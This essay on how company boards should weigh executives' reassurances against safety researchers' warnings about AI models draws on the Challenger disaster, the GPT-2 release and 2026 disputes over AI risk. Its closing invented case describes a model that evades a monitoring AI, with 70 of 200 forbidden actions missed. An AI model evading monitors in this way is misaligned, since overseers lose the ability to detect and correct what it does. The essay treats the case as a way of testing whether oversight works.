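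Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favor of it. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves. Thiokol came back on the line, called the data inconclusive and recommended launch. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

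Lund explained his change of mind differently. He testified that he was used to having to show NASA that a rocket was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues ended up trying to prove that it would fail, and they could not. Boisjoly had no figures for the risk either. So a customer's displeasure could change the recommendation without anyone lying, because it moved the burden of proof onto the people giving the warning. Directors can check whether the safety staff have to show that a model is dangerous or the executives have to show that it is safe.

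The engineers' warning never reached the most senior officials. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, that bad weather at sea might prevent ships from recovering the boosters promptly. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, which he regarded as settled at his own level. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The paperwork certifying the flight was several inches thick but contained nothing about the joint problems, and the Commission found that NASA had played those problems down in management briefings as they grew. Senior officials heard no objection from the engineers and took that as a good sign, the same mistake as in the example of the blocked warnings.

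The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found a similar gap across the whole programme. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

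| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Both groups had technical training, but the manufacturer's engineers were about thirty times as confident as Marshall's. The outsider was the most worried. The critics would expect this if having a stake distorts judgement, but Feynman gathered much of his information in informal interviews, and the groups may have relied on different data.

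Feynman thought that management might have given the figure to assure the government of NASA's success and keep its funding, or might have sincerely believed it after losing touch with the engineers. The first explanation is strategic misreporting, while the second requires no motive. Either way, the figure was poor evidence. NASA officials had argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They would have reached that number however dangerous the shuttle was, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1. By contrast, the range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman judged from this that careful work might bring the failure rate for such rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

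### Warnings that nobody counted

People remember Boisjoly because he was right. If engineers had raised equally grave objections before dozens of flights that landed safely, few people outside NASA would have heard of them, and a manager who had heard them all would have had some reason to doubt the next one. The Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, but the testimony is less one-sided than a short retelling suggests. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like those before many earlier flights. He also said that he went over the data with several advisers during the break and that none of them disagreed. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint. Soot had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, which made it harder to blame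 the cold.

A warning means less if engineers often object to safe launches too. Suppose 1 launch in 100 ends in disaster and engineers object to every one of those. If they also object to 5% of the safe launches, an objection raises the chance of disaster from 1% to about 17%. If they object to half of the safe launches, it raises the chance only to about 2%. In both cases, a history of disasters would show an ignored warning before each one. The testimony about that night contains no count of earlier objections, so a board cannot use Challenger to judge how much weight to give a warning.

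Counting would be difficult, however, because a safe landing does not show that a warning was false. If cold weather raised the risk to 1 in 10, an engineer who objected to every cold launch would be right each time, even though nine in ten of those launches would go well. Feynman compared NASA's confidence in its past successes to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. And when managers heed a warning, no accident follows, so the warning can look like needless caution.

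The number of false alarms affects the value of warnings much more than the value of reassurances. Management's estimate can be tested more fairly by counting every flight after Challenger, rather than picking out the disasters. The shuttle flew 110 more times, and NASA lost one more orbiter, Columbia, in 2003. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the expected number of losses was about one. At management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing even one was about 0.1%. The close match with the engineers' estimate is partly luck, because NASA had redesigned the booster joint in the meantime and the engineers may have become more pessimistic after the accident. Neither point can explain why management's estimate was wrong by a factor of several hundred or more.

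NASA's managers had called off the launch the previous day because of high crosswinds. But Mulloy testified that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, and the managers had to judge that risk themselves while under pressure to fly. A board may reasonably discount an executive's reassurance less when she reports that a model met a limit fixed in advance than when she reports that, on balance, she is comfortable.

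### What executives would lose

On one view, the people who run AI companies have the best possible reason to get the answer right, because they have a lot to lose from a disaster. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI companies would face "incredible" civil and criminal liabilities if their models caused damage. The calculation about a $10 million gain also fails if the disaster would kill the executive, since no bonus would make up for that.

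Limited liability weakens the point about money. So does timing, because the rewards of a launch come soon and are nearly certain, while a warning can cost money immediately. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in premarket trading on the day of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK, though the fall may have had other causes.

A more basic reply is that a loss deters only people who expect it. While Thiokol's managers were deliberating, Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the range for which the motor was qualified. NASA's managers went ahead and were testifying before a board of inquiry within weeks. They had plenty to lose, but they did not believe the joint would fail.

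Competition can also turn the fear of catastrophe into a reason to hurry. Karpf thinks each leading executive has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his own company getting there first. Someone who believes this will see a delay as dangerous too, because it gives a less careful rival time to catch up. His fear of disaster may be sincere and still make him a poor judge of whether to delay this model.

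The objection that executives also have reason to fear a disaster is strongest for disasters that are sudden, enormous and easy to trace to one company. An executive has much less to fear from a model that makes thousands of small frauds easier, since the victims may never learn which system the criminals used. Directors could therefore discount a reassurance about scattered harms more heavily than one about a catastrophe that would ruin or kill the executive.

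### What executives know

A late release can lose a company both customers and its technical lead, according to Inc. Russia. Safety staff may know little about how much a delay would hurt the company, while executives know which customers are about to leave and what rivals are planning. A board that ignored everything its executives said would lose this information.

A board can use the facts executives provide and still discount their reassurances, because most of those facts have no bearing on whether the system is dangerous. Mulloy told the Commission that a 53°F limit might have postponed the launch until April. That was a fair point about the schedule, but it wasn't evidence of whether cold rubber would seal a joint. A board can take the executives' word on the cost of waiting, or check it with the sales department, and assess the danger separately.

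Some commercial facts affect the risk. If a rival will release an equally capable model next week, holding this one back may prevent little harm. Executives may also know that the first customers have their own strong security. Such claims deserve some weight, but they are convenient for the people making them, so directors should ask for the evidence.

Managers may have technical evidence too. Thiokol's managers had tests in which an O-ring still sealed after large pieces had been cut out of it. The worst erosion in flight was only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong. Mulloy also cited two tests in which an O-ring had worked at 30°F. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him whether those tests had used an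 actual joint, and he said they had not. A director with no engineering training could have asked the same question.

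## The case for discounting warnings of danger

Critics say that safety researchers would give the same report whatever the facts, which is also the fault the researchers see in executives. Some critics say that people take safety jobs because they already expect a catastrophe. Others say that AI companies profit when the public fears their products. A director who accepts either argument has a reason to give a warning less weight, even if she thinks executives' reassurances should be discounted too.

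### Convinced before the evidence

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made the selection argument in an interview quoted in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). He said that effective altruism was the dominant culture of Silicon Valley's AI labs and called it a "doomsday cult" that had been predicting the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "before AI was a thing".

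Nobody in the early 2000s could have tested a 2026 model to learn how dangerous it is. Someone who was already certain then that AI would be dangerous, and later took a safety job for that reason, might warn about almost any powerful model. But safety researchers' worry can also reflect knowledge. People who study epidemics worry about them more than most, partly because worriers choose the subject and partly because the subject is worrying. A director who knows only that safety researchers are gloomy can't tell how much of the gloom comes from who enters the field and how much from what they learn there.

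Karpf thinks the people warning of danger are sincere, but that their sincerity is no reason to believe them. By his account, practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community, which formed online with the aim of thinking more clearly. Members' careers, fortunes and love lives are tied to that community, so someone who decided that the danger was small could lose friends as well as work. He also predicted that Jacob Coxon, who had just left a well-paid job at Anthropic to deliver his warning, would soon have another in AI safety. If such jobs are easy to find, a researcher gives up less by resigning than it appears. However, Karpf does not say how many safety researchers are rationalists, and calling the community a "cult", a label he endorses, does not show which of its conclusions are wrong.

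The science writer Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, was dismayed that the press asked so little about where the warnings of September 2026 came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He argues that Silicon Valley has long promoted a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. He accepts that AI poses serious risks, including disinformation, job losses and perhaps help with bioweapons, but none of these requires a machine that wipes out humanity.

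For a board, Ball's complaint concerns expertise as much as motive. A researcher may know better than anyone how a model answers questions about a virus and still know little about whether an amateur could grow one. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, wants "many different kinds of expertise" in the debate. Directors could follow that advice by asking a virologist whether an amateur could grow the virus, which would also bring in someone from outside the safety community.

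### Who pays for the warnings

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until May 2026 and now co-chairs his science council, calls the network behind the warnings the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he drew on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. Weiss-Blatt documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She put the donors' combined spending on extinction-level risks from AI at more than $1 billion. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* reports that Moskovitz's organisation, Open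 Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor and had made AI safety a priority in 2016.

Some of those donors have also invested in the companies. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that sides with Sacks, points out that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A fund associated with him recommended more than $2 million in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, one of the groups that spread Coxon's warning within minutes. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and people who know each other and share a cause can react quickly without instructions.

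Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that a risk is no less real because some wealthy people take it seriously. He also noted that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about. This weakens Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the public's distrust. Sacks had cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but the two countries differ in many ways besides American philanthropists' spending.

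Adelstein is right that the source of the money cannot make a warning false, but it does affect how many independent opinions a board has. Suppose ten organisations all say a model is dangerous, and their shared donor would have stopped funding any that became optimistic. The ten would agree however weak the case was, even if the donor had never influenced anyone's opinion. A director who hears the same warning from many outside experts should therefore find out whether an organisation in that field could conclude that the danger was small and still pay its staff.

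### The cost of a needless delay

A safety team's importance grows with the danger it reports, and its budget and say over release dates may grow too. The harm from an unnecessary delay falls mostly on customers, shareholders and anyone the model would have helped.

This can lead an honest researcher to object too readily, just as a large bonus can lead an honest executive to accept too much risk. Suppose a needless delay would cost a researcher $10,000, mostly through her shares, while a disaster she failed to flag would cost her $10 million in lost career and reputation. Her own interests then favor objecting whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. If the true chance is 0.3% and the public's limit is 0.5%, as in the earlier example, she will call the model too dangerous even though the public would gain from its release. Asking her for a probability and leaving the limit to the board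 removes this difference, as it does for executives.

The argument is weaker for staff who own a lot of shares in the company or whose managers punish bad news. It is strongest for people with secure funding and no shares who answer to others who already expect the worst. That describes some outside experts better than it does employees.

### GPT-2

The usual example of an alarm that later looked excessive is OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it published a much smaller version and held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.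 Far more powerful models now write email for millions of people, so the caution over GPT-2 can look slightly silly.

OpenAI's defence did not depend on GPT-2 turning out to be dangerous. Its researchers said at the time that they were not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. They expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish. Releasing the model in stages gave them time to study how people might misuse each version and how well software could detect text it had written. Waiting nine months was also easy, since GPT-2 was a research project with no customers waiting for it. However, the delay may not have provided much protection, because by August two graduate students had trained and released a copy of about the same size.

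Most warnings that people heed can never be checked, but this warning can be, because OpenAI eventually released GPT-2. Anyone could download it, and nobody has documented its widespread use for propaganda, though some misuse may have escaped notice because machine-written text is hard to identify.

One such episode should slightly reduce a board's confidence in the next warning. Suppose that directors are sure the safety staff would warn about 90% of dangerous systems, but think it equally likely that they warn about 30% or 70% of safe ones. If the directors start with a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, a warning raises it to 16.7%. If they then see the staff raise one false alarm, the higher rate becomes more likely, and the next warning raises the chance of danger from 10% to 14.7%. A board needs many more cases before it can treat a team as habitual alarmists. The episode should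 also count more against the people who were involved in it. Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so it is part of his record, but it is much weaker evidence about a researcher who was at school in 2019.

A harmless outcome does not prove that the warning was wrong, just as safe landings did not prove that warnings about the shuttle were wrong. OpenAI gave no percentage, so nobody can tell whether it was overconfident. If a company recorded a probability of harm for each model, its board could tell after enough releases whether the warnings were overconfident.

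Critics also conclude from the episode that declaring a text generator too risky to publish got OpenAI far more press attention than a routine research paper would have.

### What companies gain from alarm

Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, develops that idea in a commentary for Fortune, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He argues that AI is very expensive and has an unproven business model, so its makers have to persuade investors and customers that it is extraordinarily powerful. Warning that AI could end civilisation helps them do this because it implies that AI can also handle routine tasks such as answering emails. Coxon had written that the fears inside the labs were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that the danger can be real and the warning can still help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

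The argument that warnings of danger benefit AI companies does not require anyone to lie. A sincere researcher posts a warning, reporters repeat it, and an investor concludes that the company must own something remarkable. The company has done nothing except employ the researcher. This makes the argument hard to refute, but it also limits what the argument can show. If the warning would have appeared whether or not it helped sales, the benefit to the company is no evidence that the warning is exaggerated. To discount the warning because of that benefit, a board would need some sign that it had changed what people said, for instance that managers steered reporters toward the most pessimistic researchers and away from calmer ones.

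On 27 September 2026 the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain, in a report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI to kill people. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes a similar point in Prospect, arguing that people who build rules around "a future fantasy" lose sight of where power lies now. The same could happen in a boardroom if a chief executive spends an hour on the risks of superintelligence. That leaves less time to discuss last month's hacking incident, and directors may still think him unusually candid.

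Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, a company that sells data on private investments, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the AI companies' public offerings. A company that investors regard as the safest bet can more easily raise money and make deals for computing power, and smaller rivals then struggle to keep up. He called this advantage "a wall or a moat" and expected the top companies to get rich from it while giving safety as the reason.

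Sacks thinks Anthropic wants the government to protect it from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements. In May 2025 he said that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic hyped them far beyond the evidence. By October he was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to its own benefit. In August 2026 he likened Amodei's plan for testing models before release to a queue at the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences.

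Rules can exclude smaller rivals because compliance often costs the same whatever a company's size. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, published by Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the safety movement, predicts that smaller firms would face impossibly high costs under Amodei's proposals. If a compulsory test cost $50 million (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend about 0.07% of a year's revenue on it, at its recent rate, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half.

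The evidence about what the companies want only partly fits this theory. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre, which could provide it. They proposed to write their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. In the autumn of 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company that wanted rules to crush small rivals would normally prefer strict ones. Weak rules and friendly auditors make more sense for a company that wants lighter regulation for itself, which is also a form of capture. Alternatively, Anthropic may just have thought that a weaker bill was more likely to pass.

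Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made both accusations. In January 2026 he suggested that companies lobbying for strict rules might not have society's interests at heart (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*). Hong (2026) reports in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* that by September he was saying AI companies wanted to be "relieved of the laws we do have". He offered no evidence for this and admitted that he did not know their motives. He said the warnings made "no sense" to him, so the people giving them must have hidden reasons.

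Inferring bad faith from warnings of danger works only if nobody could sincerely believe them. Huang puts the chance that the world ends by 2030 at zero. If he is right, it is natural to wonder why anyone would claim otherwise, but the accusation of bad faith then depends on the judgement in dispute. The accusation gives a director who does not already share his certainty no reason to discount the warnings.

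Huang also has a stake, since AI companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips in a slowdown. When a reporter asked why Americans should trust him, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on the safe use of AI, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. AI executives could say the same of their own companies. Sacks, a technology investor, and Sankar, whose company sells AI software, have interests too. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) that industry insiders are promoting the attack on safety advocates' motives, though he agrees that well-funded advocates deserve scepticism too. A listener who discounts the critics because of their interests still has to weigh the warnings themselves, along with any reasons she already had to doubt them.

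Sacks has a better argument about conduct. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said of Amodei in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. People who thought their own product might kill everyone would surely stop making it, so the fact that executives keep building it suggests they do not quite believe what they say. The companies answer that a less careful rival would carry on without them. That answer is coherent, but it also justifies whatever they were going to do anyway. Before accepting it, a board should ask what evidence would make the company stop.

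A person can doubt the companies without doubting the safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and leads the AI Futures Project, told the Associated Press that the executives' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action. He thinks the danger is real but the companies' alarm is useless or even harmful.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In an October 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander answered the charges against the companies. He has many readers among rationalists and was Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might escape human control, so he is defending friends and his own views. He called the theories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

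He first argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, a computing prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. A professor who owns no AI shares gains little from a scheme to profit from the stock market, so this is good evidence against the idea that the fear persists only because people want to make money.

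Some of his examples are less independent than he suggests. Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Others on the list, including Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, left OpenAI and then founded or led safety organisations, so they belong to the community that Karpf distrusts. Their cases show that people can be frightened without being on a company's payroll, but don't answer the complaint about selection. The academics in the survey are harder to discount on that ground, because most of them did not choose safety as a career.

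Alexander mentions in passing that the third Turing winner, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The rest of his essay objects to this kind of hint about motive. LeCun dismissed such fears for years before he started that company, so the defence Alexander later gives Amodei applies to LeCun as well.

One defence of the executives is that they gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei was not working in the technology industry, he debated how to prevent an AI catastrophe with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, and others. The record of the debate runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former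 public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wanted governments to regulate it. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, suggested that it might need regulation, and later agreed to give $10 million to research on AI safety. Musk had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, contrary to Alexander's claim that he had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk said he made the investments to keep an eye on the technology.

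These statements are strong evidence that executives did not invent the danger. If they had made it up to sell models or to influence Congress in 2026, they would have had little reason to argue about it in 2013. The statements also count against the crudest version of the capture theory, since Altman and Musk asked for regulation when they had no leading AI company to protect.

The early record does not rule out exaggeration, because a person can hold a belief sincerely for a decade and still state it more loudly when doing so becomes useful. Sacks said in 2025 that Anthropic was taking legitimate concerns and presenting the most sensational version. Altman wrote in 2015 that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Founders of AI companies usually count themselves among the good guys, so a suspicious reader could see self-interest even in this early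 statement.

The early dates also support the complaint about selection. Alexander argues that the fear cannot be a sales pitch because it predates the companies, and Sankar uses much the same fact to argue that it cannot be a scientific finding, because it predates the technology. Both can be right, since Amodei plainly neither invented his worry for the stock market nor got it from testing Claude.

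Alexander's remaining reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and events in September 2026 give him some support. The warnings drew hearings and hostile politicians, and Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. Companies rarely advertise in ways that make voters want to halt their industry. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction in public, though a company that wanted to spread fear would let them talk. The companies do this mainly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic.

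The argument from stupidity is weaker than it looks, because companies do sometimes adopt foolish plans and this one may not have been so foolish. Two months after the outcry, investors bought the shares that Anthropic offered. Nobody can say whether the warnings raised or lowered the price, but they evidently did not deter the buyers. A company might also want its chief executive to speak gravely about AI in general while its staff keep quiet about particular models, and that policy would look exactly like the one Mowshowitz describes. The argument also doesn't apply to Serazio's version, in which nobody planned the benefit.

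### From a general fear to a particular model

A researcher who has expected AI to cause a catastrophe since 2013 has held that belief through every release since, including the harmless ones. If her warning about a new model expresses only that belief, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, because she would have given it whether or not the model was dangerous. But if she has also tested the model and the result surprised her, her warning contains information the directors lack, and her long-held belief is no reason to dismiss it.

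Directors can separate a safety researcher's prior beliefs from her new evidence by asking how far the evidence moved her. Suppose she put the chance that a model was dangerous at 50% before the tests and 75% afterwards. Her odds have tripled, from 1:1 to 3:1, so she is treating the test results as three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. Directors who started at 10% and accept her reading of the tests should move to 25%. They do not have to adopt her 75%, because that figure also depends on her starting point. A colleague who was at 75% both before and after the tests may sound just as alarmed, but he has given them no new reason to worry.

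One weakness of the method is that a person who expects danger may also read an ambiguous result as more alarming than it is. Someone outside the safety community can check for this by looking at the same results. Directors should also get the researcher's starting estimate in writing before the tests begin, because she may honestly misremember it afterwards.

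## The case for judging the evidence and leaving motive out

Philosophers have long objected to judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it, a mistake they call the genetic fallacy. One variety, the circumstantial ad hominem, dismisses a view because it suits the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the legal limit. The studies serve the owners' interests but may still be sound. Likewise, a director who rejects a reassurance because the executive owns shares, or a warning because the researcher belongs to a movement, has learned nothing about the model.

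C. S. Lewis mocked the habit in a 1941 essay, part of which Futility Closet (2023) reprints. His invented hero, Ezekiel Bulver, is five years old when he hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The father is right, and she could have checked his claim with a ruler. But Bulver decides that he need never refute anyone, since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain the error. Lewis called this "Bulverism". In a passage quoted in a reader comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he adds that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes.

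### A charge that fits everyone

Scott Alexander makes a stronger objection in his essay *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). He writes that a critic could accuse him of conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of liberal bias because he is an atheist psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone can find a bias behind any opinion, so finding one does not help a listener decide which opinion is right.

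Disputes about AI fit this pattern well, because most of the stakes in an AI company can push a person either way. If a safety researcher warns the board, a critic can say she is protecting her field's importance, and if she reassures it, the critic can say she is protecting her shares. A critic who can explain away any report this way would make the accusation whether the report was true or false, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way.

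Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, describe the same trap from the point of view of the accused. Wilma sits on the board of a coal company and joins a discussion of acid rain. If she says people exaggerate the problem, her critics say the company's money has biased her. If she says the problem is serious, they call her a hypocrite for working there. Dario Amodei is in much the same position. When he says a model is safe, critics can point to his shares, and when he says AI is dangerous, David Sacks asks why he keeps building it.

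The accusation also replaces the question the board has to answer. Alexander points out that a person can do little with the news that she may be biased. She examines her opinion again and finds that it still seems right. But if a director tells a researcher that all her tests were in English, she can run some in Chinese.

### Arguments and testimony

The usual reply is that even if it is a fallacy to dismiss an argument because of the speaker's motives, it need not be a fallacy to doubt testimony for that reason. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, notes that listeners often accept an argument's premises on the speaker's word. A vested interest can then be a good reason to doubt the premises, although Bondy doubts that it can weaken the step from premises to conclusion. Suppose a researcher argues that a monitor missed a third of a model's forbidden actions, that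 the company's limit is one in twenty, and that the model therefore fails. The conclusion follows from the premises whoever makes the argument, but the claim that the monitor missed a third is testimony until someone checks it. Directors mostly receive testimony, so the traditional fallacy covers only a small part of what they hear.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, offers questions for judging an ad hominem attack, including whether the original argument depends on the speaker's credibility and whether the attacker concludes that the speaker deserves less trust or that the claim is false. In Walton's example, a parent who smokes tells her child not to. The child can reasonably question her sincerity, but he would be wrong to dismiss her argument, because she may have good evidence that smoking harms the lungs. A director makes the same mistake if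 she decides that a model must be safe because the people who fear it have something to gain.

This reply only partly answers Alexander's objection. Even with testimony, if a motive can be found for every witness, that motive is no reason to trust one witness less than another. Directors need to know how much the motive changes what each witness says. Alexander accepts a charge of bias when it adds surprising information, when someone can measure the bias, or when a less biased source is available.

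Reminding a board that its chief executive owns shares gives it no new information. If the directors already considered his shares when they estimated how often he would reassure them, discounting his assurances further would count the same fact twice. They might not know, however, that he also owns part of a supplier. Doubts about a company's own tests are useful if another laboratory can run the tests, but a director who thinks everyone who understands the models is biased has no expert left to consult.

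### When evidence of bias should lower confidence

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines several ways of concluding that an opponent is biased. The worst starts from the belief that one is right. If the opponent is equally intelligent and well informed, and has not simply made a mistake, only bias seems to explain the disagreement. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss any opponent, even one who knows more. Jensen Huang reasoned much like this when he said that the warnings about AI made no sense to him and so the people giving them must have hidden motives.

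A better way to discount an opinion does not depend on who is right. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you hear two teenagers, Kirsten and Aksel, play in a music contest. You are sure Kirsten played better, but the man beside you prefers Aksel. Then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own, because fathers are rarely impartial about their children. But if he is a professional judge whose training helps him set such feelings aside, discounting his opinion may be a mistake.

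Before discounting a speaker's judgement, a listener needs good reason to think that the suspected influence distorts this kind of judgement and affects this speaker. The listener should also have looked for anything that might counteract it. Directors can easily skip this last step. A safety researcher may belong to a community that expects disaster, but she may also have written down her pass mark before the test and asked a sceptical colleague to score the results. Ballantyne thinks people seldom look for such things in those who disagree with them.

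Ballantyne applies the same standard to the listener. People tend to check themselves for bias by introspection, which usually doesn't detect it. He compares them to a pilot flying so high that lack of oxygen may be impairing her judgement. Her fuel calculations will seem fine to her either way, so rechecking them proves little, and she needs an oxygen detector. Similarly, a director who owns shares can't rule out bias just because she feels impartial.

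A director's own bias can matter as much as the speaker's. Suppose she would put the chance of danger at 20% if she owned no shares, but owning them has led her to put it at 10%. If she correctly gives the safety staff's warning a likelihood ratio of 3, her estimate rises to 25%, when it should have risen to 43%.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a review of a book by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, considers disputes in which each side has equally good reason to accuse the other of bias. Kelly argues that a person who really is unbiased will generally be in a stronger position to hold firm. The reviewer objects that she may be more likely to be right without being any more rational, since she has no better grounds for her confidence. The objection matters to a board because directors cannot choose to trust the unbiased side until they know which side that is.

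Ballantyne concludes that people should hold their controversial views less confidently, because they can't explain away disagreement as often as they would like. He also discusses recusal, in which a journal editor or dean steps aside from a decision. People are poor judges of when to step aside, so he would prefer a method that excluded them at the right times, though he is unsure how it would work. A board could bar shareholders from voting on releases. At Anthropic, both members of the safety and risk committee gain when the share price rises, so a strict rule would leave the committee empty.

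### A model that evades its monitors

An invented case shows when motive matters. A company uses a monitor, a second AI system that watches a model and flags forbidden actions. Company policy allows the monitor to miss no more than 5% of those actions. The safety team tells the board that the new model evades the monitor. In tests, the model took 200 forbidden actions and the monitor missed 70, or 35%.

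The team hands over its logs, which contain the tasks, the model's actions, the monitor's scores and the threshold for raising a flag. An outside laboratory runs the same tasks on the same model and finds that the monitor missed 66. It then hardly matters whether the team wanted the model to fail. The directors can give the result almost the same weight as a test they watched themselves, even if every member of the team gains from a delay.

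Directors may still find it hard to ignore motive. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who has just heard a colleague call the safety team a cult may find its logs less convincing, even though the insult has no bearing on them. The board could ask the laboratory to present its own result first, without mentioning the safety team.

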